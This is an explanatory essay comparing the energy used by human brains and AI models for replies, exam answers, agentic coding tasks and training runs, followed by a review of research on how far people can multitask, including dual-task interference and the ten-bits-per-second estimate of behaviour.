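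Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts of the brain's power toward speech because a person can't switch off the brain's other processes. Perhaps only part of that power should count, since speech is only part of what the brain does during a conversation.

Someone could instead count only the extra energy the brain uses during a task. This is often less than 5% of its baseline, so speech would use about 0.3 joules per word or less. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would give 30 joules per word. The 0.3-joule figure is the most relevant to how efficiently neurons process language, though it leaves out the baseline activity that makes speech possible. The 30-joule figure is more relevant to the energy needed to keep a person working.

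The computer's figure depends just as much on what we count. The benchmark behind Olin-Ammentorp's comparison measures only the GPUs' energy. Luo and colleagues measured the whole server, but not the building's cooling. When busy, the server used 0.92 joules per token, or about 1.8 joules per word, which is less than a third of the brain's 6 joules. When it handled one request at a time, it used about 60 joules per word, ten times as much as the brain. The model's advantage therefore depends on many users sharing the same chips.

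Words aren't all equally useful, and some take more work than others. A person can speak 200 words a minute about the weather but may need an hour to write 200 words of a legal contract. Some models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user never reads. A whole reply is a better unit than a word because it includes all of that work.

Several estimates put the energy for an ordinary chatbot reply well below one watt-hour:

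- Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. A narrower method that counts mainly the active chips would have given 0.10.
- Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for leading models in efficient, large-scale use. The middle half of their estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60.
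- Altman has given 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT, as Fortune (2026) reported. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he didn't explain how OpenAI arrived at this number or what it includes.
- Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. This includes a share of the energy that went into developing the model.

A 20-watt brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds and 0.6 watt-hours in 108 seconds. A person could say about 140 words in 43 seconds, with no time left to read the question or look anything up. Altman is therefore probably right that AI has caught up with people in energy per answer for ordinary questions.

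This conclusion applies only to typical requests. Some of Gemini's text prompts may use far more energy than the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning tasks and agents use over ten times as much energy as a normal query. None of these figures accounts for the quality of the reply.

### Energy per correct answer

Exams make it possible to compare energy use at roughly equal quality. Yang and Armour tested 86 freely downloadable models on seven sets of problems and measured the energy the GPUs used. One set contained 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each model attempted every problem four times. Yang and Armour divided the energy for all the attempts, including the failures, by the number of correct answers.

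Twenty-nine configurations, each a particular model run in a particular way, scored at least 80%, using between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to medium effort, and the least efficient was GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since gpt-oss-120b ran on a single workstation GPU and GLM-4.7 on a server with eight H100s.

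Yang and Armour didn't test people, but human energy use can be estimated for comparison. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At 20 watts, the brain uses 4 watt-hours per problem attempted. A contestant who solves 12 of the 15, or 80%, therefore uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, while one who solves only five uses 12 watt-hours per correct answer.

Multiplying the models' figures by 1.7 to account for the rest of the data centre gives a range of about 2.6 to 85 watt-hours. The models therefore use from about half to 17 times as much energy as the brain of a contestant with a similar score. Counting the contestant's whole body raises the human figure to 25 watt-hours, which is about ten times what the most efficient model uses and less than a third of what the least efficient uses.

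These results don't show that either brains or models are more efficient in general. The differences between models are as large as the differences between models and people. Across all seven problem sets, for example, a Granite model from IBM scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as one of Google's Gemma models, which scored 79.5.

Much of the variation comes from "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and Armour ran 44 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether they had thinking turned on. Thinking multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average, while the median gain in score was only 4.5 points. The score fell in eight of the pairs.

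The test's rules may partly explain the falls. Yang and Armour cut off answers at a fixed length, 32,000 tokens for AIME, and marked an answer wrong if the model hadn't reached a result by then. Models hit the limit on 17% of requests with thinking turned on and 3% with it off. When they raised the limit for four models, scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, but the models used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

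Luo and colleagues also measured energy use on AIME problems, from the 2022 to 2024 contests, but ran them one at a time. With thinking turned on, their server used 87 watt-hours per problem attempted, about 22 times the contestant's 4 watt-hours. The server drew around 70 times the power of a brain but took under four minutes per problem, compared with the contestant's 12.

Sharing the server would bring the model's energy use much closer to the human figure. The model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem, which would take only 2.7 watt-hours at the busy server's 0.92 joules per token. That estimate is probably too low for such long answers, because Yang and Armour found that the last tokens in a very long answer could take two to five times as much energy as the first ones.

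This kind of exam suits language models unusually well because the problems are short and the answers are easy to check. Yang and Armour also couldn't measure the energy use of the leading closed models, which run on their developers' own computers. Their results cover capable models that anyone can download, and the most powerful systems may use considerably more energy per problem.

### Agents and longer tasks

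Energy use rises sharply when AI systems work as agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. This can continue for dozens or hundreds of steps.

Luo and colleagues ran 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in existing software for an agent to fix. The server used about 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours) per task, which is about 35 minutes at its average power of 1,406 watts. A brain would take 41 hours to use the same energy, and a whole human body would take about eight. A programmer who fixed the problem in an hour would therefore use about an eighth of the agent's energy, counting the whole body.

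Part of the reason is that the agent had the server to itself. It also had to process a growing record of its previous steps, and the GPUs were mostly idle while software tests and other commands ran. As a result, the server used 63 times as much energy per token of output as it did when answering ordinary requests from many users.

Commercial services spread this energy use across many users, so the figure of 830 watt-hours is probably too high for them. The roughly 51,000 tokens the agent wrote per task would take 13 watt-hours at the busy server's energy per token, about as much as a brain uses in 40 minutes. That figure is too low because agents also have to reread their earlier work and wait for tools. An agent on a well-used server should use an amount of energy between these two figures.

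Even 830 watt-hours of electricity costs about 17 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Yang and Armour use. That is far less than a programmer's wages for the same job.

Less direct measurements from everyday use suggest similar amounts of energy. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 separate runs of the model and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier material that the model reread, which takes much less energy per token than processing new material.

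Hausfather couldn't meter Anthropic's servers, so he used published estimates to convert the tokens into energy. He estimated about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a plausible range of 60 to 290. That is roughly 600 times the energy of a median chatbot prompt and as much as a brain uses in seven and a half hours. His average day with Claude Code took 3 kilowatt-hours, more than the 2.4 his whole body would use in 24 hours at 100 watts.

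He describes himself as a heavier user than most. His median session took about 600 watt-hours, but he cites an estimate of 41 watt-hours from another user, Simon Couch, whose sessions involved far fewer runs of the model. The environmental software company Watershed estimates 50 to 500 watt-hours for a task in which an agent runs a leading model 5 to 50 times. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, says that reasoning, video and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

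Whether an agent uses more energy than a person depends on how much work it replaces. Hausfather's 150 watt-hours for a prompt is the energy the brain uses in seven and a half hours, or the whole body in an hour and a half. Some prompts replace that much work, but others only make a small correction.

Agents also fail, and the energy they use on failed attempts belongs in the total. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, express this with a formula. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then

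energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

Failed attempts add to the energy used per completed task. On average, there is one failure for each success when half the attempts succeed, and three when a quarter do. If Luo and colleagues' agent succeeded half the time, and its failures used as much energy as its successes, each completed task would take 1,660 watt-hours instead of 830.

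Abkin and colleagues used this measure to compare versions of two models that stored each parameter in either 4 or 8 bits, on 29 programming and data-analysis tasks with automatic checks. The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average, but they sometimes made more mistakes or repeated finished work. In one task, a query about business sales, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens, so it used 29% more energy overall. In the worst case, a 4-bit version used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task as the 8-bit version.

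When none of an agent's attempts succeed, p is zero and the energy per completed task is undefined. These comparisons can therefore cover only tasks that AI systems already complete at least some of the time. They can show that a model uses less energy than a person to solve a maths problem, but not how much energy a future system would use for tasks that no current system can complete.

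## Energy used to learn: training runs, a human lifetime and evolution

Trained models can answer many questions using about as much energy as a brain would, but training them takes far more energy than a person uses growing up. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain would take about 1.8 million years to use that much.

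The size of the brain's advantage in learning depends on whether we count its training as one lifetime, the evolution of the species, or some mixture of the two.

### What counts as training a brain

The case for comparing a training run to a human lifetime is that people learn things like Mandarin and algebra through experience, which changes their synapses much as training changes a model's parameters. The genome is also far too small to specify what those synapses store. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, more than 75,000 times as much. On this view, the genome is like the program a developer writes before training starts. It sets the network's layout and learning rule and leaves the parameters to be learned.

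The argument for counting the energy used by evolution is that animals are born with reflexes, drives and ways of learning that evolution produced, whereas developers usually begin training a model with random parameters. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. If people learn quickly because of what evolution built in, then leaving out evolution's energy use makes the brain look more efficient than it is.

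Altman used this argument when he discussed the energy it takes to train a human. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also counted the evolution of "the 100 billion people that have ever lived". Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

If each of those people used 100 watts for 25 years, Altman's total would be about 2.2 trillion megawatt-hours, enough for seven million training runs like Grok 4's. Including our earlier ancestors would add much more.

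But most of that energy went into keeping people alive, and evolution was also shaping immune systems and digestion. A bigger problem is that Altman counts all of this energy for humans and none of it for language models, which depend on the same history. The models learn from text people wrote, in languages people developed, about science people worked out.

Training a model is probably best compared with a mixture of a human lifetime and evolution, since a model that starts from random parameters has to acquire some of what evolution gave the brain as well as what a child learns. But nobody knows how much of evolution to include, and the ratio of training energy to biological energy could be almost anything depending on that choice. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra avoided choosing by using a lifetime and evolution as the bases for separate estimates of the computation that training might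 need.

A human lifetime is the most useful baseline for comparing energy, because it has a definite length and every new person has to go through it. Evolution matters more as a reason to doubt that a model starting from random parameters could learn as fast as a child.

### A lifetime in watt-hours and FLOP

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours:

20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours

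Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, because the whole body may help gather the information we learn from. Over 25 years, that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours.

Both figures include energy that has little to do with learning. A child's brain also uses energy to see, move and keep the body going, so the total covers two decades of running the brain as well as training it.

On the other hand, they leave out schools, heating, transport and everything else involved in bringing someone up. Epoch AI's figures for energy use in the United States work out to about 81 megawatt-hours per person per year, or about 1,600 over twenty years. Grok 4's training used about 190 times that much. A fairer multiple is perhaps 400 to 600, because the American figure includes all the energy in fuel while Grok 4's is for electricity alone, and a power plant burns two or three units of fuel energy for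 each unit of electricity.

The brain's lifetime computation is its speed multiplied by time. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds (about 32 years). His full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Frontier training runs

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 starts from 246 million hours of work by H100 GPUs, each with a maximum power of 700 watts. It then multiplies by 2.03 for the other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because hardware in training usually draws less than its maximum:

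246 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kilowatt-hours

The number of GPU-hours is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

Energy estimates for other leading models are scarce, but Epoch AI has estimated the FLOP used to train several of them. The table adds a figure for Claude Opus 4 from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column assumes that every developer used as much energy per FLOP as xAI did for Grok 4, so it is only a rough guide.

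| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Brain lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP | Rough training energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 310 GWh |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 93 GWh |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 41 GWh |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 6 GWh |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 4 GWh |
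| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 3 GWh |

Epoch AI labels the FLOP figures for Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 speculative. It gives no figures for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of them may have used more than Grok 4, since the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

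Even the smallest training run in the table used far more energy than the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years, while a person grows up. Training gpt-oss-120b took roughly 870 times that amount, although the model could match a contestant's brain in energy per correct AIME answer. For Grok 4, the ratio is about 88,000.

The ratio has grown because developers have chosen to train larger models on more data. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 1,300 megawatt-hours, only about 370 times the brain's figure. Developers can also reach the same level of ability with a lower ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about as well as Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, with about a fiftieth of the estimated training computation.

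The final run also uses only part of the energy that goes into developing a model. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went into experiments, dead ends and models that were never released. If xAI divided its computing in the same way, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours. Counting those failed experiments strengthens the case for counting some of evolution's failures on the human side.

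### Operations or hardware

The energy gap combines two differences: the number of operations and the energy used for each one. A brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours in a billion seconds, so Grok 4's training took about 56,000 times as much. How that factor divides depends on how much computation the brain performs:

| Estimate of the brain's computation | Grok 4's training FLOP ÷ brain's lifetime FLOP | Grok 4's energy per FLOP ÷ brain's |
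|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 500 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 | 11,000 |

The two factors in each row multiply to about 56,000, because the energy totals don't depend on the estimate of the brain's computation. In the middle row, Grok 4's training would still use 500 times as much energy as the brain even if its hardware were as efficient as the brain. In the bottom row, the hardware's lower efficiency accounts for nearly all of the gap.

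A model uses more energy per operation than a brain, but when it writes a reply, it can offset this by doing less computation. In training, it does hundreds or thousands of times more computation than the brain, at the low and middle estimates of the brain's computation, so it uses more energy per operation and also performs more operations.

### The amount of data

Models do so much computation in training partly because they learn from an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI puts the training of Llama 3.1-405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training usually takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. The amount of text must therefore have been about

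3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 15.6 trillion tokens

At two tokens per word, that is almost 8 trillion words. Reading them aloud without a break at 200 words a minute would take about 74,000 years.

Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens. Even someone who heard five hours of continuous speech every day for 20 years would hear about 440 million. Llama's training text was nearly 80,000 times as long as the first amount and roughly 18,000 times as long as the second.

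The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how well models learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants in its main tracks can use at most 100 million words. In the first contest, the winning entries did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. So part of the data gap comes from how developers usually train models, and better methods can reduce it.

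The tests mostly covered grammar and language understanding, though, which is far less than a model would need to practise law. Using less data also doesn't necessarily save much energy, because a model can go through the same text many times. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computation generally scored higher.

Counting words also leaves out most of what a child takes in, including sight, touch, movement and other people's reactions. A child's experience could easily contain more data than Llama's training text. But people who are blind from birth learn language and reason as well as anyone else, so general intelligence can't require all that visual data.

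The gap extends beyond language. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 20 years would play about 73,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 5 million in training. The program became stronger than any human player, but the strongest people got very good with far fewer games.

Some of the extra text also gives models a wider range of skills than any one person has. A leading model can write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer questions about medicine and tax law, so it is fairer to compare its training with the upbringings of many people. But breadth explains only part of the difference, since even 1,000 specialists would together have heard far fewer words than Llama's training text contained.

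### Updating every parameter

The standard training method also uses a lot of computation for each piece of data. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, every parameter helps process every token, and the software calculates a correction for each parameter. This takes about 2.4 trillion FLOP per token, whether the token is part of a difficult proof or the word "the".

Olin-Ammentorp says that the brain's learning mechanisms mostly change the regions involved in a particular experience. Olin-Ammentorp also says that no one has found an equally selective and effective way to update all of a language model's parameters, so developers keep using the energy-intensive method.

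Many recent models, however, are partly selective. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Using every parameter for every token would have taken almost 11 times as much computation. Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text as Llama, using about an eighth of the computation.

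The energy needed to train a model depends as much on the amount of text as on the model's size. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used in 25 years of human life, 22 megawatt-hours, with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. At Grok 4's energy per FLOP, 22 megawatt-hours would be enough to train such a model on about 600 billion tokens. Training it on as much text as Llama was trained on would take 26 times as much energy.

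### Learning after training

A person can learn a colleague's name in seconds, or a new job in a few months, without starting from infancy. At 100 watts, the whole body uses about 220 kilowatt-hours in three months, but that energy also keeps the person alive and often working.

A language model can use new information from a conversation, but its parameters normally stay the same, so the information is lost unless other software stores it. To make lasting changes, the developer has to train the model further, which can take much less energy than the original run. But developers also keep training new models from scratch on much of the same text, so what a model learns may be useful only until it is replaced, unlike a person's early learning, which lasts for life.

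With current methods, part of the 310 gigawatt-hours goes into relearning what the previous model had already learned. If models could keep learning with little extra energy, a developer could do one large training run and build on it for many years.

### Sharing one run among many users

The comparison so far is between one training run and one person, but developers can copy a trained model with very little energy. Thousands of copies can then work at once, all with the same skills. Each person has to learn separately, though books and teachers save them from rediscovering everything.

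The full energy of a reply is therefore

energy per reply = training energy ÷ number of replies + energy to produce one reply

Suppose a billion people used Grok 4 each week, about as many as Ostrovsky says were using ChatGPT in June 2026. If each sent ten messages a week for a year, the model would write 520 billion replies. Dividing the 310 gigawatt-hours of training energy among them adds 0.6 watt-hours to each, as much as a brain uses in under two minutes. If writing a reply took 0.24 watt-hours, as it does for the median Gemini prompt, training would account for most of the energy per reply, but the total would still be small.

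With 10 million users instead, training would add 60 watt-hours to each reply, enough to power a brain for three hours. The addition would also be larger if the model were used for less time. If a billion people used it for only three months, training would add 2.4 watt-hours to each reply. By mid-2026, no model since GPT-4 had led the Epoch Capabilities Index for much longer than three months, although models usually stay in use after they lose the lead.

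At 3.5 megawatt-hours per brain, training Grok 4 took as much energy as the brains of about 88,000 people use while growing up. Counting the whole body for 25 years, it took as much as about 14,000 people use. A model that did the work of more people than that would have taken less energy to train than they did.

Using AI rarely saves the energy needed to raise and educate a person. People who use a chatbot would have grown up and gone to school anyway, so the energy used to train it is added to the energy used to raise and educate them. The comparison makes more sense for specialised training, since a model could replace some human learning if, for example, fewer people had to spend years learning to translate contracts. Human training also often fails to produce the desired skill. Only a tiny share of the people who study Go seriously become champions, whereas every copy of a champion program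 plays equally well.

Sharing a model among many users doesn't reduce the energy needed to train it, and that total is the relevant figure for whether a developer can build a more general system. xAI had to supply all of Grok 4's training energy before anyone could use the model. The electricity was affordable. At Epoch AI's assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, it cost $25 million to $62 million, out of an estimated $490 million for the whole run.

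A run that needed 100 times as much energy would be much harder, because even spread over a year it would draw about 3.5 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of the largest AI data centre. Repeating Altman's 100 billion lives would be infeasible, since they used about as much energy as the world would generate as electricity in 70 years at today's rate.

The energy argument about training is therefore strong only if AI has to repeat a large part of evolution's work. Language models are evidence that it doesn't, at least for language and mathematics. They start from random parameters and reach a high level of ability with a tiny fraction of the energy that evolution used, although they rely heavily on text that evolved brains produced.

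## What "parallel multitask processing" means, and how far people do it

Someone who accepts these figures for chatbot replies and training runs can still object that a brain does many kinds of work at once. Information from each also has to reach the others within a fraction of a second, as when a person talks to a friend while walking through a crowded market, so it might not be enough for a machine to run a separate program for each.

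People can't answer many unrelated requests at once the way a language model on a busy server can. But Olin-Ammentorp writes that they combine information from several sources, plan, and act simultaneously. Olin-Ammentorp adds that the brain stays fast and efficient without batching, the pooling of many users' requests that AI chips rely on. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) suspect that the brain's mix of two kinds of parallel processing is fundamental to its ability to adapt. They say that understanding how the brain balances the two may be crucial to designing human-level AI.

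"Parallel multitask processing" can mean at least three different things:

- Parallel hardware: many physical parts work at the same time.
- Breadth: one system has many skills, whether or not it uses them together.
- Multitasking: one system carries out several tasks at the same moment.

A driver who talks while steering seems to have all three. Millions of cells in the driver's eyes respond to light at once. The driver can also cook and fill in a tax return at other times. And the driver appears to be steering and talking at the same moment.

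A system can have one of these without the others. A GPU that does thousands of multiplications at once to recognise a single photograph has parallel hardware but isn't multitasking. An interpreter who knows six languages has breadth but speaks only one at a time.

### What runs together and what doesn't

The brain's hardware is parallel. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that each of the retina's million or so output fibres carries the result of a separate calculation on one part of the image. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and every module then analyses its own small patch of the image.

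People easily walk, talk and respond to their surroundings at the same time, while the brain regulates the body in the background. But as Petri and colleagues point out, hardly anyone can plan a grocery list while multiplying large numbers in their head.

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews a simple experiment that psychologists have used to study this limit since 1931. In one version, a participant hears a tone and presses a button according to its pitch, and also sees some digits on a screen and says the highest one aloud. The experimenter varies the time between the tone and the digits and measures both reaction times.

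When the gap is long, the second response is nearly as fast as normal. As the gap shrinks, the second response slows, often by almost one millisecond for every millisecond removed from the gap, while the first response may hardly change. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It can reach hundreds of milliseconds, even when one task uses the ears and a hand and the other uses the eyes and the voice.

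Pashler's explanation is a bottleneck: people can perceive two signals at once and carry out two movements at once, but they can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to make it. Either task alone then takes 400 milliseconds. When both signals arrive together, the second choice has to wait until the first one ends:

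| Gap between signals | Wait before the second choice | Second reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 200 ms | 600 ms |
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| 200 ms or more | none | 400 ms |

Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who is slow to fill in a deposit slip loses no time if they would have had to wait in the queue anyway, but one who talks to the teller for three extra minutes delays everyone behind them.

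Experimenters have tested the comparison's predictions by slowing one stage of a task. Dimming the second signal should delay the response less when the tasks overlap, because the extra perception happens during the wait. Several experiments found this. Making the second choice harder should add the same delay however far apart the signals are. In one experiment, an illogical arrangement of buttons added about 60 milliseconds at both short and long gaps.

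If the bottleneck is in choosing a response, lengthening the first movement should hardly affect the second task, because the first choice is already over. When participants had to press three keys instead of one, they finished the first response about 489 milliseconds later, but the second response came only 64 milliseconds later. That small delay still suggests the bottleneck isn't the whole explanation.

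Retrieving something from memory and rotating an image in the mind also have to wait, but looking for a familiar shape doesn't. Participants who were choosing which button to press in response to a tone could search a briefly shown display for a green T almost as accurately as when the two tasks were far apart in time.

### A bottleneck or shared capacity

Many psychologists prefer a different explanation, that people divide a limited mental capacity among their tasks, so the tasks continue at once but more slowly. This fits everyday experience, since a driver can give less attention to a conversation when traffic gets heavy.

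These explanations are hard to distinguish with the usual experiment, because experimenters normally ask participants to give the first response as quickly as possible. Participants might be able to share their capacity between the tasks but choose not to because of this instruction.

Pashler asked participants to treat the two tasks as equally important. If they could share capacity between the tasks, some should have done both at once, but more slowly. Most participants did one task first and then the other. The rest made both responses almost together in a fixed rhythm, which a bottleneck would also allow. Pashler concedes that a single study can't rule out sharing.

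Studies of longer activities often find that people can smoothly trade performance on one task for performance on another. Pashler thinks this could come from switching between the tasks rather than doing both at once, as a plumber can serve two houses in a day by spending the morning at one and the afternoon at the other.

*A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) presents a stronger challenge to the bottleneck. It reports that a computer model called EPIC reproduces reaction times from these experiments well, even though the model assumes people can apply separate sets of rules at the same time. The delays alone therefore don't prove that people can't make two choices at once, because they might be queuing the tasks as a strategy.

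Practice helps, but it may not remove the limit. Pashler found no evidence that the delay disappears with practice, though he thought the question needed more study. Practised tasks take less time, so switching between them is less disruptive. People may also learn to choose a whole sequence of actions as one unit, as an experienced driver might when changing gear.

### The driver who talks

Braking, one of a driver's most practised actions, shows the same delay. *Central interference in driving* reports that drivers in a simulator braked later when another task came just before the car in front braked.

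Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012) measured the delay in 48 people using a laptop driving simulator (*The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*). The participants followed a car and braked when its brake lights came on. On some trials they also had to respond to a coloured rectangle, a tone or a vibration in the steering wheel by pressing a paddle or saying "one" or "two".

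Participants braked 174 milliseconds later when the two signals came together than when they were 350 milliseconds apart. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 5.4 metres during that 174-millisecond delay. The delay was 291 milliseconds when participants answered the rectangle with the paddle, but only 96 milliseconds when they answered the tone aloud, the closest of these tasks to having a conversation.

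This difference seems to support a version of capacity sharing in which seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands draw on partly separate resources. But the evidence is weak, because the delay didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between types of task. The participants also knew that the car in front would brake on more than half of the trials. Drivers on a real road have less warning, and conversation is harder than saying "one" or "two".

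Pashler suggests that people can talk while driving because much of driving consists of watching for things such as pedestrians, which can continue while the driver thinks about something else. When drivers notice a danger, they can quickly drop the other thought. Steering and speaking also need new choices only some of the time, so the driver can often make a choice for one task between choices for the other. This doesn't always work, and the Psychonomic Society's *Tracking down the bottleneck* says there is strong evidence that using a phone while driving is dangerous.

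A talking driver is therefore multitasking, but less than it appears. Seeing, steering and producing speech overlap, while decisions about the road and the conversation mostly seem to happen one at a time.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that all of a person's deliberate behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

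Their main example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Other activities give similar results. A record holder in a memory contest memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Choosing which button to press when a light flashes gives about 5 bits per second, and recognising objects gives 30 to 50.

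The senses take in far more information than people express in behaviour. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate the ratio of sensory intake to behaviour at about 100 million to one.

The low figure depends on what counts as behaviour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a difference counts only if it changes the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. This rule excludes most of the typist's posture, breathing and eye movements.

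The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected to this omission. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second.

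That calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the one before. But a knee that is bent now will probably still be bent a tenth of a second later, so the true figure for posture with those settings must be lower. Measuring more joints more finely would raise it. Even 465 bits per second is about two million times less than the senses take in.

Narrower definitions give an even lower rate. Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) that people can select and prioritise only about 3 to 4 bits of information per second.

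None of these figures measures how much computation the brain performs. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves produces five bits, whether the choice took a second or an hour of thought. A low rate of information in behaviour is evidence that people don't pursue many deliberate tasks at once, but it doesn't show that a computer with little processing power could choose the same actions.

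### Why sharing causes interference

A shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain why people have to think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that a fruit fly can fly, navigate, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and that the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister called the inability to think many thoughts at once "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

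Petri and colleagues have a possible explanation. In their theory, each task connects one kind of input to one kind of response. Two tasks can interfere if they share an input or a response, or if the network has learned a third task that connects the input of one to the response of the other.

When the word RED is printed in green ink, reading the word links written words to speech, and naming the ink links colours to speech. A network that tries to do both at once activates "red" and "green" in the same speech output, so the two responses conflict.

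Now suppose the network has to read the word aloud and press a button for the colour of the ink. These tasks share neither an input nor a response, so a network trained only on these two can do them together. But if it has also learned to name colours, using the same internal representation of green as it uses for the button, then activating that representation also activates the spoken word "green", which makes it harder to do the first two tasks at once.

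A network could avoid this by learning a separate representation of colour for each task, but it would then learn more slowly. Suppose learning to recognise colours takes 1,000 examples, and learning each response to them takes another 100. The network needs 1,200 examples to learn both to name colours and to press the buttons with a shared representation, and 2,200 with separate ones. But with separate ones, it can then press the button while reading aloud.

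Petri and colleagues tested the theory on 480 small artificial networks, which they trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They mapped which tasks shared representations and used the map to predict how many tasks each network could do at once. The predictions almost perfectly matched the number of tasks the networks could perform together at over 90% accuracy.

They also calculated that the largest set of tasks that don't conflict grows in proportion to the network's size. But people can't always choose which tasks come up together, and the expected number of randomly selected tasks that a network can do at once grows much more slowly. If the brain works like this, adding neurons wouldn't do much to help a person hold two conversations at once.

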